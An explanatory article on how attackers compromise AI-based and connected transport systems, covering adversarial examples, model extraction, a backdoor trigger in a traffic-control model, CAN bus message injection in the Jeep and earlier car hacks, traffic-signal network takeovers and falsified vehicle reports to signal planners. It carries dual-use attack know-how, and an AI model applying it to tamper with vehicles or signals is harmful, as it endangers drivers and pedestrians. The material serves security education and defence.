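# How attackers compromise AI-based transport systems: data breaches, model reverse engineering and hardware tampering

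## What AI-based transport systems consist of and how they can be attacked

An AI-based transport system is a vehicle, traffic control or mobility service in which a trained model makes or influences operating decisions. A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters. An algorithm tunes these parameters on example data, so a programmer does not have to write out each rule. Self-driving cars are the most familiar example, but the term also covers ordinary cars with lane-keeping assistance, signal controllers that set the length of green lights based on measured traffic, and software that assigns taxis to passengers.

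Attackers can compromise AI-based transport systems in three main ways. They can steal data that helps them prepare an attack, reverse engineer a deployed model from its outputs or hardware, or tamper with the equipment the model depends on. Ordinary software flaws matter in all three, because trained models run on computers and networks with the same weaknesses as any others.

### One decision inside a self-driving car

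As a car approaches a stop sign, its cameras record images, its radar measures the distance and speed of objects, and on many vehicles a LiDAR unit also measures distances by laser. The mix of sensors varies a good deal between makers. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla, compared with 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi.

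The driving computer, which runs the car's perception and planning models, aligns these streams in time and space. A perception model turns them into a list of objects, such as a stop sign and a cyclist, with their positions and speeds. Other models predict where the cyclist will go. The planner then computes a path and speed that will stop the car at the line, often as a series of points to pass through. Many times a second, a controller compares the car's actual motion with that plan and works out how much to steer and brake.

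In many cars, those commands travel over the CAN bus, a shared network that carries short messages between the vehicle's electronic control units (ECUs). ECUs are small computers that run the car's separate functions. The ones for braking and steering drive the actuators, the parts that physically move.

Trained models run only some of the steps. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) finds that AI dominates in locating the car, perceiving the scene and planning, and plays a smaller part in control. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes modular designs, which divide the work among separate models, from end-to-end designs, in which one model or group of models turns sensor data into driving decisions.

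How a car combines its sensor data also affects its security. If it merges camera and LiDAR data early, a disturbance in one stream can spread into the combined data before the system has checked it. If the system first makes a separate decision from each sensor's data, it can compare those decisions, but Gupta and Passerone note that it may lose some of the benefit of reasoning over all the data together.

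### The systems around the car

A self-driving car depends on systems outside the vehicle. Test vehicles and customers' cars record driving data, and some of it goes to the maker over the telematics link, the vehicle's mobile data connection to the maker's servers. Engineers select and label the useful scenes, train new models on them in data centres, and send the results back as over-the-air updates, which the car downloads and installs. Before installing an update, the car normally checks a digital signature to confirm that it came from the maker. An attacker who gained control of the training data, or of the signing and distribution of updates, could affect many cars without physical access to any of them.

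Outside firms supply parts of this chain. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021) lists models pre-trained by third parties among the components carmakers must secure. Some designs also spread training across the vehicles through federated learning. The vehicles exchange model updates instead of raw recordings, which keeps sensitive data local but gives each participant some influence over the shared model.

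Cars also exchange radio messages, called V2X messages, with each other and with roadside equipment. Roadside units, which are fixed devices that sense traffic or exchange these messages, can warn of a hazard beyond a car's own view. Traffic signals have controllers in roadside cabinets, often linked to a city control centre, and researchers have applied trained models to signal timing. Attackers can also target these models. Fernández Llorca and colleagues list an experiment in which a traffic-control model caused a jam after a hidden trigger, planted during training, was activated through vehicle position data.

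Mobility platforms, such as ride-hailing and robotaxi services, coordinate many vehicles, using models to match cars to passengers, forecast demand and choose routes. To do this, the platforms hold trip histories, live locations and account details for large numbers of people, so attackers may target a platform for its records alone.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers describe the damage from an attack by the property it breaks. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data or the model. Integrity means that no one has changed the data, models or equipment without authority, and that the models and equipment work as designed. Availability means that the system works when someone needs it.

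Attacks on sensors show the difference between a loss of availability and a loss of integrity. Cao and colleagues class an attack that makes a sensor unusable, which is a loss of availability, as jamming. They cite a 2015 experiment in which Petit and colleagues blinded a camera with bright light. Spoofing feeds the sensor false signals, so the car keeps working but with wrong information. This is a loss of integrity and may be harder to notice.

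Copying a car's model breaches confidentiality without changing how the car drives. Gupta and Passerone accordingly rate model extraction, the rebuilding of a model without being given it, as a direct threat to confidentiality with no identified effect on integrity. This rating is fair for the theft itself but leaves out the later attacks that the theft can make easier. They note this risk for side channels, which leak information through a computer's timing, power use, emissions or memory traffic: knowing a model's structure or parameters makes it easier to change the model's behaviour later. Stolen source code also makes such attacks easier, as does a server password that also opens the update system.

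Security also differs from safety, which concerns the harm a system does to people and things around it. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a security failure can, but need not, cause physical damage. They also warn about the use of accident statistics, because a fault that would occur by chance once in a million times may occur every time if an attacker controls the trigger. A good record in ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence that a system can resist attack.

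### The three routes

The first route is stealing data that helps an attacker prepare an attack. For example, an intruder might copy a carmaker's internal files and find the credentials for a server that sends commands to vehicles. The theft itself does not affect vehicles on the road. What the intruder could do next depends on whether the credentials still work and what the server allows.

The second route is reverse engineering the model. An attacker may send the model many inputs and use its outputs to train a surrogate model, an imitation that can be studied offline. The attacker may also observe the hardware while the model runs. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite work in which researchers stole AI components by observing data on an internal connection of a kind found in autonomous vehicles.

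The third route is tampering with equipment, such as a sensor, an ECU, a signal cabinet or the driving computer. In fault injection, for example, an attacker disturbs a chip so that it computes wrongly or skips a check. If the chip skips the check that verifies software at start-up, the computer may run a program its maker never approved.

Data breaches, model reverse engineering and hardware tampering often overlap in one attack. For example, an attacker may tamper with a driving computer by opening it to read out and reverse-engineer its model. Documents stolen in a data breach may make either task quicker.

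### What an attacker knows, and adversarial examples

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters, while one with black-box access sees only its inputs and outputs. Models in vehicles are normally trade secrets, so Fernández Llorca and colleagues assume that attackers have black-box access unless a breach has exposed the model. But they recommend white-box access for independent auditors, who should test against the worst case. Both terms describe knowledge of the model alone, so an attacker with white-box access to a perception model may know nothing about the planner that uses its output.

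The distinction matters most for adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misreads them. In the standard form the attacker looks for the change that does the most damage within a limit:

**maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε**

Here x is the original image, y its correct label (say, "stop sign"), and f the model. δ is the change to the image, ‖δ‖ its size, and ε the largest size the attacker allows. The loss L grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on a fixed set of images, whereas the attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to increase the loss. White-box access helps because the attacker can calculate directly how each pixel affects the loss.

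Small changes to an image can have large effects because they add up over many pixels. A very simple model might multiply each pixel by a weight and sum the results. If every pixel shifts slightly in the direction that favors a wrong answer, each shift has a negligible effect, but a million of them together may change the answer. Real perception models are more complicated, but the same accumulation helps explain their sensitivity to small changes.

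How δ is measured determines what the attack looks like. Limiting how much any single pixel can change produces a faint disturbance over the whole image, while limiting how many pixels can change produces something closer to graffiti. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, researchers have not agreed on which limits are realistic for self-driving cars. Any wrong answer satisfies the formula, but forcing a particular one, such as "yield" for a stop sign, is harder, and the resulting images are less likely to work on other models.

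An attacker with black-box access can still compute the alteration on a surrogate model and try it on the real one. This often works because models trained for similar tasks tend to share weaknesses. It is the clearest case of an attacker using a copied model for a later attack on integrity. The usual defences are to include adversarial examples in the training data or to filter the inputs. Gupta and Passerone report that both generally reduce accuracy on normal images somewhat and add delay, which a vehicle travelling at speed can hardly tolerate.

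### Who attacks, and from where

In practice, attackers differ first in how close they are to the target. A remote attacker works over a network and may be in another country. A nearby attacker needs radio range or a line of sight to the vehicle, and one with physical access can handle the equipment. Gupta and Passerone use "physical" more broadly, to include placing an object beside the road, and add privileged access, which is the ability to change stored data, software or model parameters. They rate attacking a camera with a printed patch as needing little capability, attacking LiDAR with a calibrated laser as needing more, and interfering with radar as needing medium to high capability.

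How close an attacker must get to a vehicle does not determine how many vehicles the attack can affect. A patch on a road affects only the vehicles that pass it. Extracting a model takes more initial effort, but cars with the same software usually run the same parameters, and Gupta and Passerone point out that an attacker can therefore reuse the result across many vehicles. Physical access to one car may thus yield knowledge about a fleet, but to control the fleet, the attacker would also need a shared channel, such as the update system, or some way of reaching the cars one by one.

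Attackers also differ in what they want and how long they have:

- An owner has lawful access to the car and can spend months on it, perhaps to unlock a paid feature. Methods developed for that purpose may be useful to others.
- A thief usually has minutes and wants the vehicle or its parts, so the locks and the immobiliser matter far more than the perception model.
- An insider, such as an employee or contractor, may start with the privileged access that outsiders would have to gain.
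- A supplier handles components or software before the carmaker receives them, and a compromise at that stage can reach every vehicle that uses the part.
- A state can buy vehicles to dismantle, recruit insiders and wait years before using what it has learned.

A defence against one type of attacker may not stop another. Limiting how many queries a remote user can send to a model, for example, does not stop an owner who has physical access to the computer.

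### From access to harm

An attack that causes physical harm generally requires five steps: the attacker gains access to a system, learns how it works, prepares the attack and changes the system's behaviour, and the changed behaviour then causes harm. For example, someone might buy a used driving computer, recover its model, use the copy to compute a misleading pattern, and place that pattern at a junction so that a passing car fails to stop and hits another. Any step can fail, so demonstrating one does not show that the whole attack would work. The recovered model may be out of date, the pattern may not work in rain or from a different angle, or the car may brake because its radar has detected the other vehicle.

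Fernández Llorca and colleagues rank demonstrations of attacks by how close they come to real driving. At level I, researchers show a flaw in a type of algorithm that cars use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection. At level II they use a driving task, at level III a vehicle or similar testbed, and at level IV a car on the road. Most of the attacks they tabulate are at level II. The on-road incidents in their list were benign or probably benign, and as of 2024 they knew of no report of a model stolen from an autonomous vehicle.

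An attack can mislead a model without changing how the car moves. Wang and colleagues, cited in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), found that attacks that made a model miss objects more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were running.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, used CARLA, an urban driving simulator, to look for the reason. They attacked three open-source driving systems with printed-style patches, with white-box access to each camera model but no access to the other components. Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three. They report steering results for two of the systems. In both, patches meant to steer the car changed the model's predicted path, but the car stayed in its lane because controllers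 or rules based on the GPS route overruled the prediction. When the researchers bypassed the model and fed in a constant left turn, the cars still stayed in their lanes until the researchers switched off the GPS rules.

That last test is as relevant to tampering as to patches, because the experimenters had complete control of the model's steering output and the car still held its course. However, these were research systems in a simulator, an attacker with physical access might also disable the rules, and an unexpected stop in fast traffic is itself dangerous. In other simulator tests, reported in *AD²* (2026), attacks that disturbed only some of the camera frames significantly degraded the driving of end-to-end systems, so a carmaker cannot count on the rest of the vehicle to compensate for a model's mistakes.

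## 2010–2015: recording in-vehicle messages to take control of cars

The attacks in those simulator tests worked through a camera. An attacker who can send messages on a car's CAN bus can bypass the camera and perception model and command the brakes directly. But carmakers do not normally publish what their messages mean, and the meanings differ between car models. Researchers therefore began by sniffing, or recording a network's traffic without altering it.

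### What a recording reveals

A classic CAN message consists of an identifier, up to eight bytes of data and a few fields for timing and error checking. The identifier labels the content, such as wheel speed, and sets the priority. If two ECUs start to transmit at once, the message with the lower identifier goes first. Every ECU on the bus receives every message and acts on those with identifiers its software recognises.

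The message has no field that proves who sent it. The error check catches electrical noise, but any sender can compute it, so forged messages pass too. This design was reasonable for a closed network on which the carmaker had chosen every device, but it lets a single added device read all the traffic and impersonate any ECU.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher wants to find the message that runs the rear wiper of a parked car. She starts recording, switches the wiper on for a few seconds and switches it off again. Three of the identifiers in her recording might look like this:

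| Identifier | Data before | Data with wiper on | Data after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4A 10 | 4C 10 | 49 11 |
| 310 | 00 00 | 01 00 | 00 00 |
| 455 | 7F 02 | 7F 02 | 7F 02 |

The data in message 120 change constantly, those in 455 never change, and only those in 310 change with the switch. After repeating the test to rule out coincidence, she leaves the switch off and sends her own copy of message 310 with the value 01. If the wiper moves, she has found the command. If it doesn't, message 310 may only report the wiper's state to another ECU, or the genuine messages may be overriding hers.

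Safety functions usually take more work to control. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes messages on a 2014 Jeep Cherokee that included a counter and a checksum, a value computed from the rest of the data. Valasek and Miller could see the checksums in a recording, but they had to recover the rule for computing them from the parking-assist unit's software. They had earlier spent a year working out the messages of a Ford and a Toyota.

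### Control from inside the car (2010)

Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego applied this approach to a complete car in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010). They plugged a laptop into the diagnostic port, which US law requires and mechanics use. They recorded traffic and sent many altered messages to see what the car would do. They tested parts on a bench, then the car on jack stands, and finally the moving car on a closed runway.

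The researchers could stop the engine, falsify the speedometer reading, and apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did with the pedal. They also replaced the software in some ECUs. Earlier work had mostly described such weaknesses in theory or demonstrated them on isolated parts, so this was the first strong evidence that someone with access to the internal network could override the driver of a real car.

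Critics disputed the importance of the result more than the result itself, pointing out that anyone who could reach the diagnostic port could also cut the brake lines.

### Removing the need for physical access (2011)

Checkoway, McCoy, Koscher and colleagues called that criticism justified in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011) and set out to test it. They used a moderately priced sedan with fewer than 30 ECUs. The maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 cars of that model that year. They assumed that the attacker could not physically access the target car's network but could study another car of the same model beforehand.

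From the 2010 work the team already knew how to control the lights, locks, brakes and engine. They packaged those messages with software for the ECUs and looked for ways to deliver the package from outside. They found several:

- **Music.** The team altered a song file so that it played normally on a PC but sent CAN messages when the car's CD player read it.
- **The garage.** A device that mechanics use to connect laptops to cars accepted commands from anyone on the same Wi-Fi network. The team wrote a program that spread from one such device to the next and could infect the cars they serviced.
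- **Bluetooth.** A malicious app on the driver's paired phone could take over the telematics unit. Without such a phone, an attacker nearby could guess the pairing code, which took about ten hours on average with the car running.
- **The mobile network.** The team telephoned the car and played sounds that encoded the attack. The driver saw no sign of the call.

Each of these gave complete control of the car's systems. In one test, two compromised cars more than 1,000 miles apart responded to the same command. For safety, the command only made their audio systems chime. The team also streamed conversation from the cabin and had an unskilled accomplice start the car and drive it a short distance without a key.

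The way carmakers buy software partly explains these flaws. Checkoway and colleagues found nearly all the flaws where one company's code met another's. For instance, the supplier's software for the phone modem allowed much longer messages than the code around it could hold. Carmakers often could not check for such mismatches because their suppliers did not give them the source code.

The car's separate CAN buses gave little protection either. A few ECUs were connected to more than one bus, and the team could reprogram one of them to pass messages between buses. Industry experts told the researchers that carmakers usually separated the buses for bandwidth and ease of integration, not for security as the researchers had once supposed.

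The experiment answered the objection about physical access, at least for this car, but the objection persisted. The team did not name the car or publish the attacks in detail, and they knew of no attack by criminals. In 2013, after Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had controlled a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius through a wired connection, Toyota replied that the industry focused on preventing wireless attacks from outside the vehicle and that it believed its systems were "robust and secure."

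### The Jeep (2015)

Miller, then at Twitter, and Valasek, of the security firm IOActive, chose their next car with that reply in mind. They compared the network designs of many models and picked the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, partly because its entertainment unit was connected to both CAN buses. They did not modify the car.

The entertainment unit accepted commands without a password over Sprint's mobile network. Sprint did not block traffic between its customers' devices, although Valasek and Miller had expected it to, so they could reach a Jeep in St. Louis from Pittsburgh. The unit's main processor could not send CAN messages itself, but a second chip could, and that chip accepted new software without checking for a valid signature. Once they had replaced its software, they could send messages to ECUs on either bus.

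Over this connection they could work the locks and turn signals. They could also stop the engine, disable the brakes and turn the steering wheel, but only at low speed, because most of the ECUs ignored maintenance commands above roughly 5 to 10 miles per hour. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) reports that further research gave them control of steering and braking at higher speeds. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, noted at the time that the cars' safety systems reduced the danger of such an attack but did not fully prevent it.

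To estimate how many vehicles were exposed, the two men scanned Sprint's network and applied a method biologists use to count animals, in which few repeat sightings suggest that much of the population remains unseen. They found 2,695 vehicles with only 21 repeats, which implied a total between 292,000 and 471,000. The method assumes random sampling, which a scan of a phone network only approximates. The eventual recall covered 1.4 million vehicles.

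They first told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014, and the company released a fix on 16 July 2015. Five days later, *Wired* described a test drive in which the pair disabled the Jeep's transmission and later its brakes, leaving it in a ditch (Scientific American, *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*). On 24 July, Sprint blocked the traffic and Fiat Chrysler announced the recall. Unpatched cars remained vulnerable to attackers within Wi-Fi range or with a small private cell tower nearby.

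Researchers had first taken control of a car remotely four years earlier. But this time the public knew the model, the attack worked from across the country on an unaltered car, and the maker had to recall vehicles over a security flaw. After that, carmakers found it hard to treat remote attacks as hypothetical. Miller and Valasek were both working for General Motors by the time of their conference talk *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack* (2025).

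### Why this matters when a model drives

None of these experiments involved a self-driving car, but they are relevant because driver assistance gave software access to the controls. Valasek and Miller could steer the cars they studied because automatic parking and lane keeping required the steering ECU to accept commands over the CAN bus. On the Jeep, the cruise-control, camera and parking units shared a bus with the brakes and power steering. If a self-driving system sends its commands over the same kind of network, an attacker with access to that network has two options.

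An attacker can bypass the model and send steering or braking commands directly on the bus. In tests by Wong and colleagues, GPS-based rules overruled the model, but such rules could not correct an injected command because it would enter after them. Only a check in the steering or brake ECU itself could reject it.

Attackers can instead leave the model in charge and give it false data about the vehicle. A planner relies on the car's speed and steering angle as well as camera data. If forged messages report 30 km/h when the car is doing 60, the planner may brake far too late even though the perception model has recognised the stop sign correctly. A system that also estimates speed from its cameras or GPS could detect the discrepancy if its designers built in that comparison.

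Injected commands also conflict with genuine ones, and cars handle the conflict differently. In the Toyota Prius, the collision-prevention system kept reporting that no braking was needed while the researchers sent messages commanding the car to brake. The brake ECU followed whichever message arrived more often, so the researchers only had to send theirs more frequently. The Jeep's brake ECU detected the contradiction and switched collision prevention off. To steer the Jeep reliably, Valasek and Miller first had to stop the genuine parking-assist unit from sending messages, which they could do only at low speed.

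Switching off is a sensible response when a driver is ready to take over. In a robotaxi with no driver, switching off would turn an attack on integrity into a loss of availability, and the car would need another way to stop safely.

### Gateways

A gateway is a computer between two parts of a vehicle's network that passes only approved messages. For instance, it might let the entertainment unit read the car's speed but block any brake command from that unit. A flaw in the unit's music player then no longer gives an attacker direct access to the brakes.

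However, the gateway must pass some traffic, and an attacker may replace its software. Miller describes the Jeep's second chip as a gateway, and says that researchers at Keen Security Lab, in China, later reprogrammed the gateway of a Tesla Model S in much the same way. Neither gateway verified its new software. Miller doubts that he and Valasek would have continued beyond the entertainment unit if the Jeep's gateway had done so. Tesla added signature checks to its gateway after the attack. Secure boot applies a similar check each time a computer starts.

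A gateway also cannot stop someone who connects behind it. In 2023 Ken Tindell, of Canis Automotive Labs, described thieves who pulled out a car's headlamp to reach the CAN wiring, attached a small device and imitated the messages that allow the car to start. Car thieves found physical access worth the trouble, though the critics of 2010 had considered it too demanding to matter much.

### Message authentication

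Message authentication would make the thieves' device far less useful. The sending and receiving ECUs share a secret key K, and the sender computes a short tag from the key and the message:

**tag = MAC(K, identifier, data, counter)**

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver does the same calculation and rejects the message if its result differs from the tag. An attacker who alters the message cannot compute the new tag without the key. The message also includes a counter that rises each time, and the receiver rejects any value it has already accepted. Without the counter, an attacker could record a valid "unlock" message with its tag and send both again later.

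The telematics unit in the 2011 sedan asked each caller to answer a random challenge using a secret key. But the unit restarted its random-number generator from the same value whenever it powered up, so calls to a parked car could produce the same challenge instead of a fresh one. Checkoway and colleagues realised that an attacker could record one correct answer and reuse it without knowing the key.

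Tags also take up space, and an eight-byte message with a 24-bit tag and an 8-bit counter has only four bytes left for data. A random guess at such a tag succeeds about once in 16.8 million attempts, which is adequate if the receiver limits failed attempts. Newer versions of CAN ease the space problem because their messages carry more data, but the carmaker still has to distribute keys to the ECUs and replace those keys when a garage fits a new part.

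Authentication does not hide the data, so an attacker can still read it. It also cannot stop an attacker from flooding the bus with traffic. An attacker who takes over an ECU that holds the key can forge messages with valid tags. This makes a self-driving car's driving computer an especially important target, because the brakes have to accept its commands.

### Intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system monitors the network for abnormal traffic. If a speed message normally arrives every 20 milliseconds and suddenly arrives every 10, a second sender may be present. The system can also check for impossible values, such as a car that goes from 20 to 90 km/h in a tenth of a second.

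The Jeep had no effective system for detecting attacks. Miller recalls attacking it successfully hundreds of times and reprogramming its ECUs tens of times, without the car ever reporting a problem to Chrysler or taking significant defensive action. He recommends that when a car detects an attack, it should warn the driver and disable the features most vulnerable to manipulation.

Detection is harder when the attacker silences the real sender and transmits on its schedule, because the message rate then looks normal. False alarms also make detection difficult. On a bus carrying 2,000 messages a second, a detector that wrongly flags one message in a million would raise a false alarm about every eight minutes. Designers therefore require several suspicious messages before the system reacts, which gives an attacker a little time.

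### What still gets through in newer vehicles

Miller complained in 2019 that no one outside the industry could tell how many carmakers used gateways to protect the steering, signed software in their ECUs or anomaly detection on the CAN bus. He suspected that carmakers did not share this information even among themselves. Most of what outsiders know about the security of newer vehicles therefore comes from people who hack them.

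Some of the entry points have changed little since 2011. In July 2025 the security firm PCA Cyber Security disclosed four flaws in Bluetooth software that OpenSynergy supplies to several carmakers. Together, the flaws let a nearby attacker run programs on entertainment units from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda, with at most one action by the user. OpenSynergy had released patches in September 2024, but each carmaker still had to install them in its own cars. The demonstrations stopped at the entertainment unit, so they give little evidence about the security of the gateways behind it.

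At Pwn2Own Automotive, a public contest held in Tokyo each January since 2024, the Zero Day Initiative pays teams for attacks that use previously unknown flaws. It counted 49 such flaws in 2025 and 76 in 2026. The totals depend on the prizes and the number of teams, and most of the targets were chargers and entertainment units, many sold separately from cars. In 2026 the French firm Synacktiv took full control of a Tesla entertainment system through its USB connection, which gave it an entry point but not control of the driving. The firm had gone further at a related contest in Vancouver in March 2024, where it used a single flaw in a Tesla ECU to gain control of the vehicle's CAN bus.

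In 2025 the firm behind the Bluetooth disclosure also demonstrated a complete attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf. Its researchers entered through Bluetooth, kept their access over the mobile network, and could turn the steering wheel while the car was moving. Unlike the Jeep, the Leaf filtered traffic between its CAN buses, but one of the flaws the researchers reported was that this filtering let through messages it should have blocked.

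## 2014 to the present: tampering with traffic signals and roadside equipment

Traffic signals became vulnerable to remote attack in much the same way as cars. They began as standalone electrical devices that ran on fixed schedules. Road agencies later added computers, and then linked the signals by radio where cables would have cost too much. Anyone who could join the radio network no longer needed to open the roadside cabinet to tamper with them.

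### A signal network in Michigan (2014)

*Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) was the first public security evaluation of a traffic signal network in use. A road agency in Michigan, which asked not to be named, let the researchers test its system of just under 100 signals. Each roadside cabinet held a controller, a small computer that reads the vehicle sensors and switches the lights. The controllers followed programmed timings and rules rather than using AI.

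The team found three weaknesses. The radios sent all their data unencrypted. The devices still had their factory usernames and passwords, which are often available online. The controllers ran old software with a known flaw. The vendor had fixed that flaw in a newer version but did not mention the fix in its update notes, so customers had little reason to upgrade quickly.

The team used a radio from the same manufacturer as the agency's to connect to the network from more than half a mile away, and reached the controller at a different intersection. They could send commands to every signal from any point on the network, changing how long each light lasted, switching particular lights or freezing a whole intersection.

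An attacker could use this control to get green lights along her own route or to delay an ambulance. Slightly wrong timings across a city would be harder to notice, because they would look like poor traffic management. Ghena and colleagues cite a Boston study estimating that retiming 60 intersections could save $1.2 million a year. Deliberately bad timings might cost a city a similar amount.

### What the conflict monitor prevented

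A conflict monitor is a separate device between the controller and the lights. Technicians set the permitted combinations of lights by connecting wires on a circuit board, so commands sent over the network cannot change them. If the controller tries to show green to two conflicting streams of traffic, or makes a yellow light too short, the monitor overrides it and switches the intersection to a safe state, such as flashing red.

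The monitor therefore prevented the most dangerous attack, a green light in every direction, but not harmful commands that used only permitted combinations, such as red in every direction or very short greens. An attacker could also trigger the monitor on purpose. Because a technician has to reset it at the cabinet, someone who did this across a city could disable signals faster than crews could restore them. The monitor protects integrity but can reduce availability, which is usually the right trade-off at an intersection.

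Engineers designed the monitor to handle faults, but it also works against attackers because the controller's software cannot override it. Some of the same researchers had studied another safety-critical device whose software could override its safety controls, so an attacker could disable them.

When the team reported the flaws, the controller's vendor replied that it had followed the accepted industry standard and that "it is that standard which does not include security."

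### False reports to a signal optimiser (2018)

An attacker can also falsify the data the controller acts on, without tampering with the controller itself. In 2014 Cerrudo, a researcher at IOActive, took control of a wireless vehicle detector of a type buried in roads. IOActive (2014) warned that flaws in such equipment could let an attacker keep lights red or green for too long. Ghena and colleagues point out that operators can update some of these detectors only with physical access, which the road surface prevents.

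Newer systems take their data from the vehicles themselves. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studied I-SIG, a signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. Cars broadcast their position and speed, and a roadside unit uses these reports to plan the signal timing. In road tests in Arizona and California, I-SIG reduced total delay by 26.6%. Its planner is a hand-written optimisation algorithm, not a trained model.

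The planner estimates when each car will reach the stop line and when the queue ahead of it will clear. It then searches for the sequence of lights with the smallest total delay:

**total delay = sum over all vehicles of (release time − arrival time)**

The release time is the moment the car can drive on. Chen and colleagues found that one false report could make a large difference, even though an intersection typically has over 100 cars in this sum. This was true even if the attacker controlled only one car and signed every message correctly.

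The planner was vulnerable because by default it planned only two stages ahead, for example one for north–south traffic and one for east–west. Each movement therefore got only one green light in the plan, and the planner prioritized serving every car. A false report of a very late arrival made it hold a green light for a car that did not exist while real cars waited elsewhere. Across 873 simulated traffic situations, the most damaging false report increased total delay by 68.1% on average. Traffic was then 23.4% worse than it would have been without I-SIG.

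With five stages, the planner could leave the late car for a later green light, and the increase fell to 11.5%. But the developers told Chen and colleagues that planning even three stages took the roadside computer more than three seconds. The plan had to be ready within the minimum green time, usually five to seven seconds, so the developers considered three stages too risky. Using two stages was sensible in normal traffic, where it caused only 6.5% more delay than using five, but it made the system much easier to attack.

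Chen and colleagues found another weakness that applies while many cars have no transmitter, because I-SIG has to estimate where those cars are. It treats the farthest stopped car that has sent a report as the end of the queue and allows 6.56 metres for each vehicle. One false report of a car stopped 131 metres from the line would produce an estimated queue of 20 cars. Even with five-stage planning, this attack increased delay by about 34%, whether 25%, 50% or 75% of cars had transmitters. I-SIG stops making these estimates once 95% of cars have transmitters, which might take 25 to 30 years in the US market.

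These percentages rely on the planner's own method of estimating delay. For a more realistic test, the researchers filmed an hour of traffic at a real intersection and reproduced it in a simulator. In some attacks, cars waiting to turn left overflowed their lane and blocked the traffic going straight on. During the jam, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute. The attacking car could be parked at a nearby petrol station.

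### Signals controlled by reinforcement learning

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to control signals. In this method, a model called a policy runs a simulated intersection many times, and a training algorithm adjusts its parameters to favour choices that reduce waiting. In one common design, the policy gives each possible next set of green lights a score:

**next lights = the option a with the highest Q(s, a)**

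Here s is the state of the intersection, such as queue lengths and speeds, and Q estimates how well traffic will flow after option a. An attacker who can falsify s looks for a small change that gives the wrong option the highest Q. The falsified state is an adversarial example made of traffic measurements instead of an image.

If 12 cars are waiting on the north–south road and 10 on the east–west road, three fake cars on the east–west road might be enough to change the decision. One wrong decision causes little delay, but each one leaves a longer queue on the north–south road. As that queue grows, the attacker has to invent more cars to outweigh it, and the false reports become easier to notice. The reports must also describe a whole number of vehicles, on the road and at plausible speeds, which gives the attacker less freedom than altering the pixels of an image would.

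An attacker with access to a model's training can instead plant a hidden trigger, as in the traffic-control experiment listed by Fernández Llorca and colleagues. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the trigger, because the model works well until the chosen pattern of vehicle positions appears. Engineers could trace I-SIG's main weakness to a single setting, but a trained policy may have no such setting to inspect, in which case they would have to search for harmful inputs by experiment.

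A conflict monitor would still block conflicting green lights whatever the policy chose, so an attack on the policy alone should cause delays rather than collisions between crossing traffic.

Trained models also supply traffic data. Knutsson (2026) reports in *Smart street sensors could be watching your city next* that New York City is expanding AI street sensors to about 100 locations to count pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. The city uses the counts for street design and traffic planning, so false counts would mislead planners but would not directly change a traffic light.

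### False objects in shared sensor data (2023)

False data can cause collisions as well as delays when cars use it to locate other vehicles. In collaborative perception, vehicles and roadside units share sensor data so that a car can, for example, detect a cyclist hidden behind a lorry. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) tested what one dishonest participant could do. They used 300 simulated scenarios for adding a false object and 300 for removing a real one, each with three to five connected vehicles.

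The attack depends on what data the vehicles share. Some designs exchange raw LiDAR points. Others use less bandwidth by exchanging feature maps, the intermediate numbers that a perception model computes from sensor data. The simplest exchange lists of detected objects.

| Shared data | How the attacker falsifies it | False object added | Real object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR points | Calculates what a LiDAR would have recorded in the false scene | 86.0% | 87.3% |
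| Feature maps | Computes an adversarial example | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object lists | Adds or deletes an entry | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The last figure is low because an object deleted from one list remains if even one honest vehicle reports it. The figures for added objects are somewhat generous because the researchers counted any overlap between the detected object and the intended position as a success.

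For feature maps, the researchers assumed that the attacker had white-box access, which is realistic because every participant's vehicle has a copy of the perception model. Timing was harder, as a LiDAR may complete a scan every tenth of a second. The researchers therefore calculated each change one scan in advance and adjusted it for the next scan.

They also recorded data from three real cars at Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan, and replayed it with the attack added. In one scenario, Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped during a right turn for a vehicle that did not exist. In another, the attack hid an approaching car while the victim car pulled out of a parking space, and Apollo reported a collision, though no real cars crashed. The researchers expect similar results if a roadside computer replaces one of the vehicles.

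As a defence, Zhang and colleagues had each vehicle share a map of the areas it saw as free or occupied. The system raised an alarm if the combined sensor data placed a car where an honest vehicle saw empty road. They report that this detected 91.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate below 3%, although their breakdown by attack type gives 81% to 84% for their own attacks in simulation. In the parking scenario, the warning came 2.1 seconds before the possible collision.

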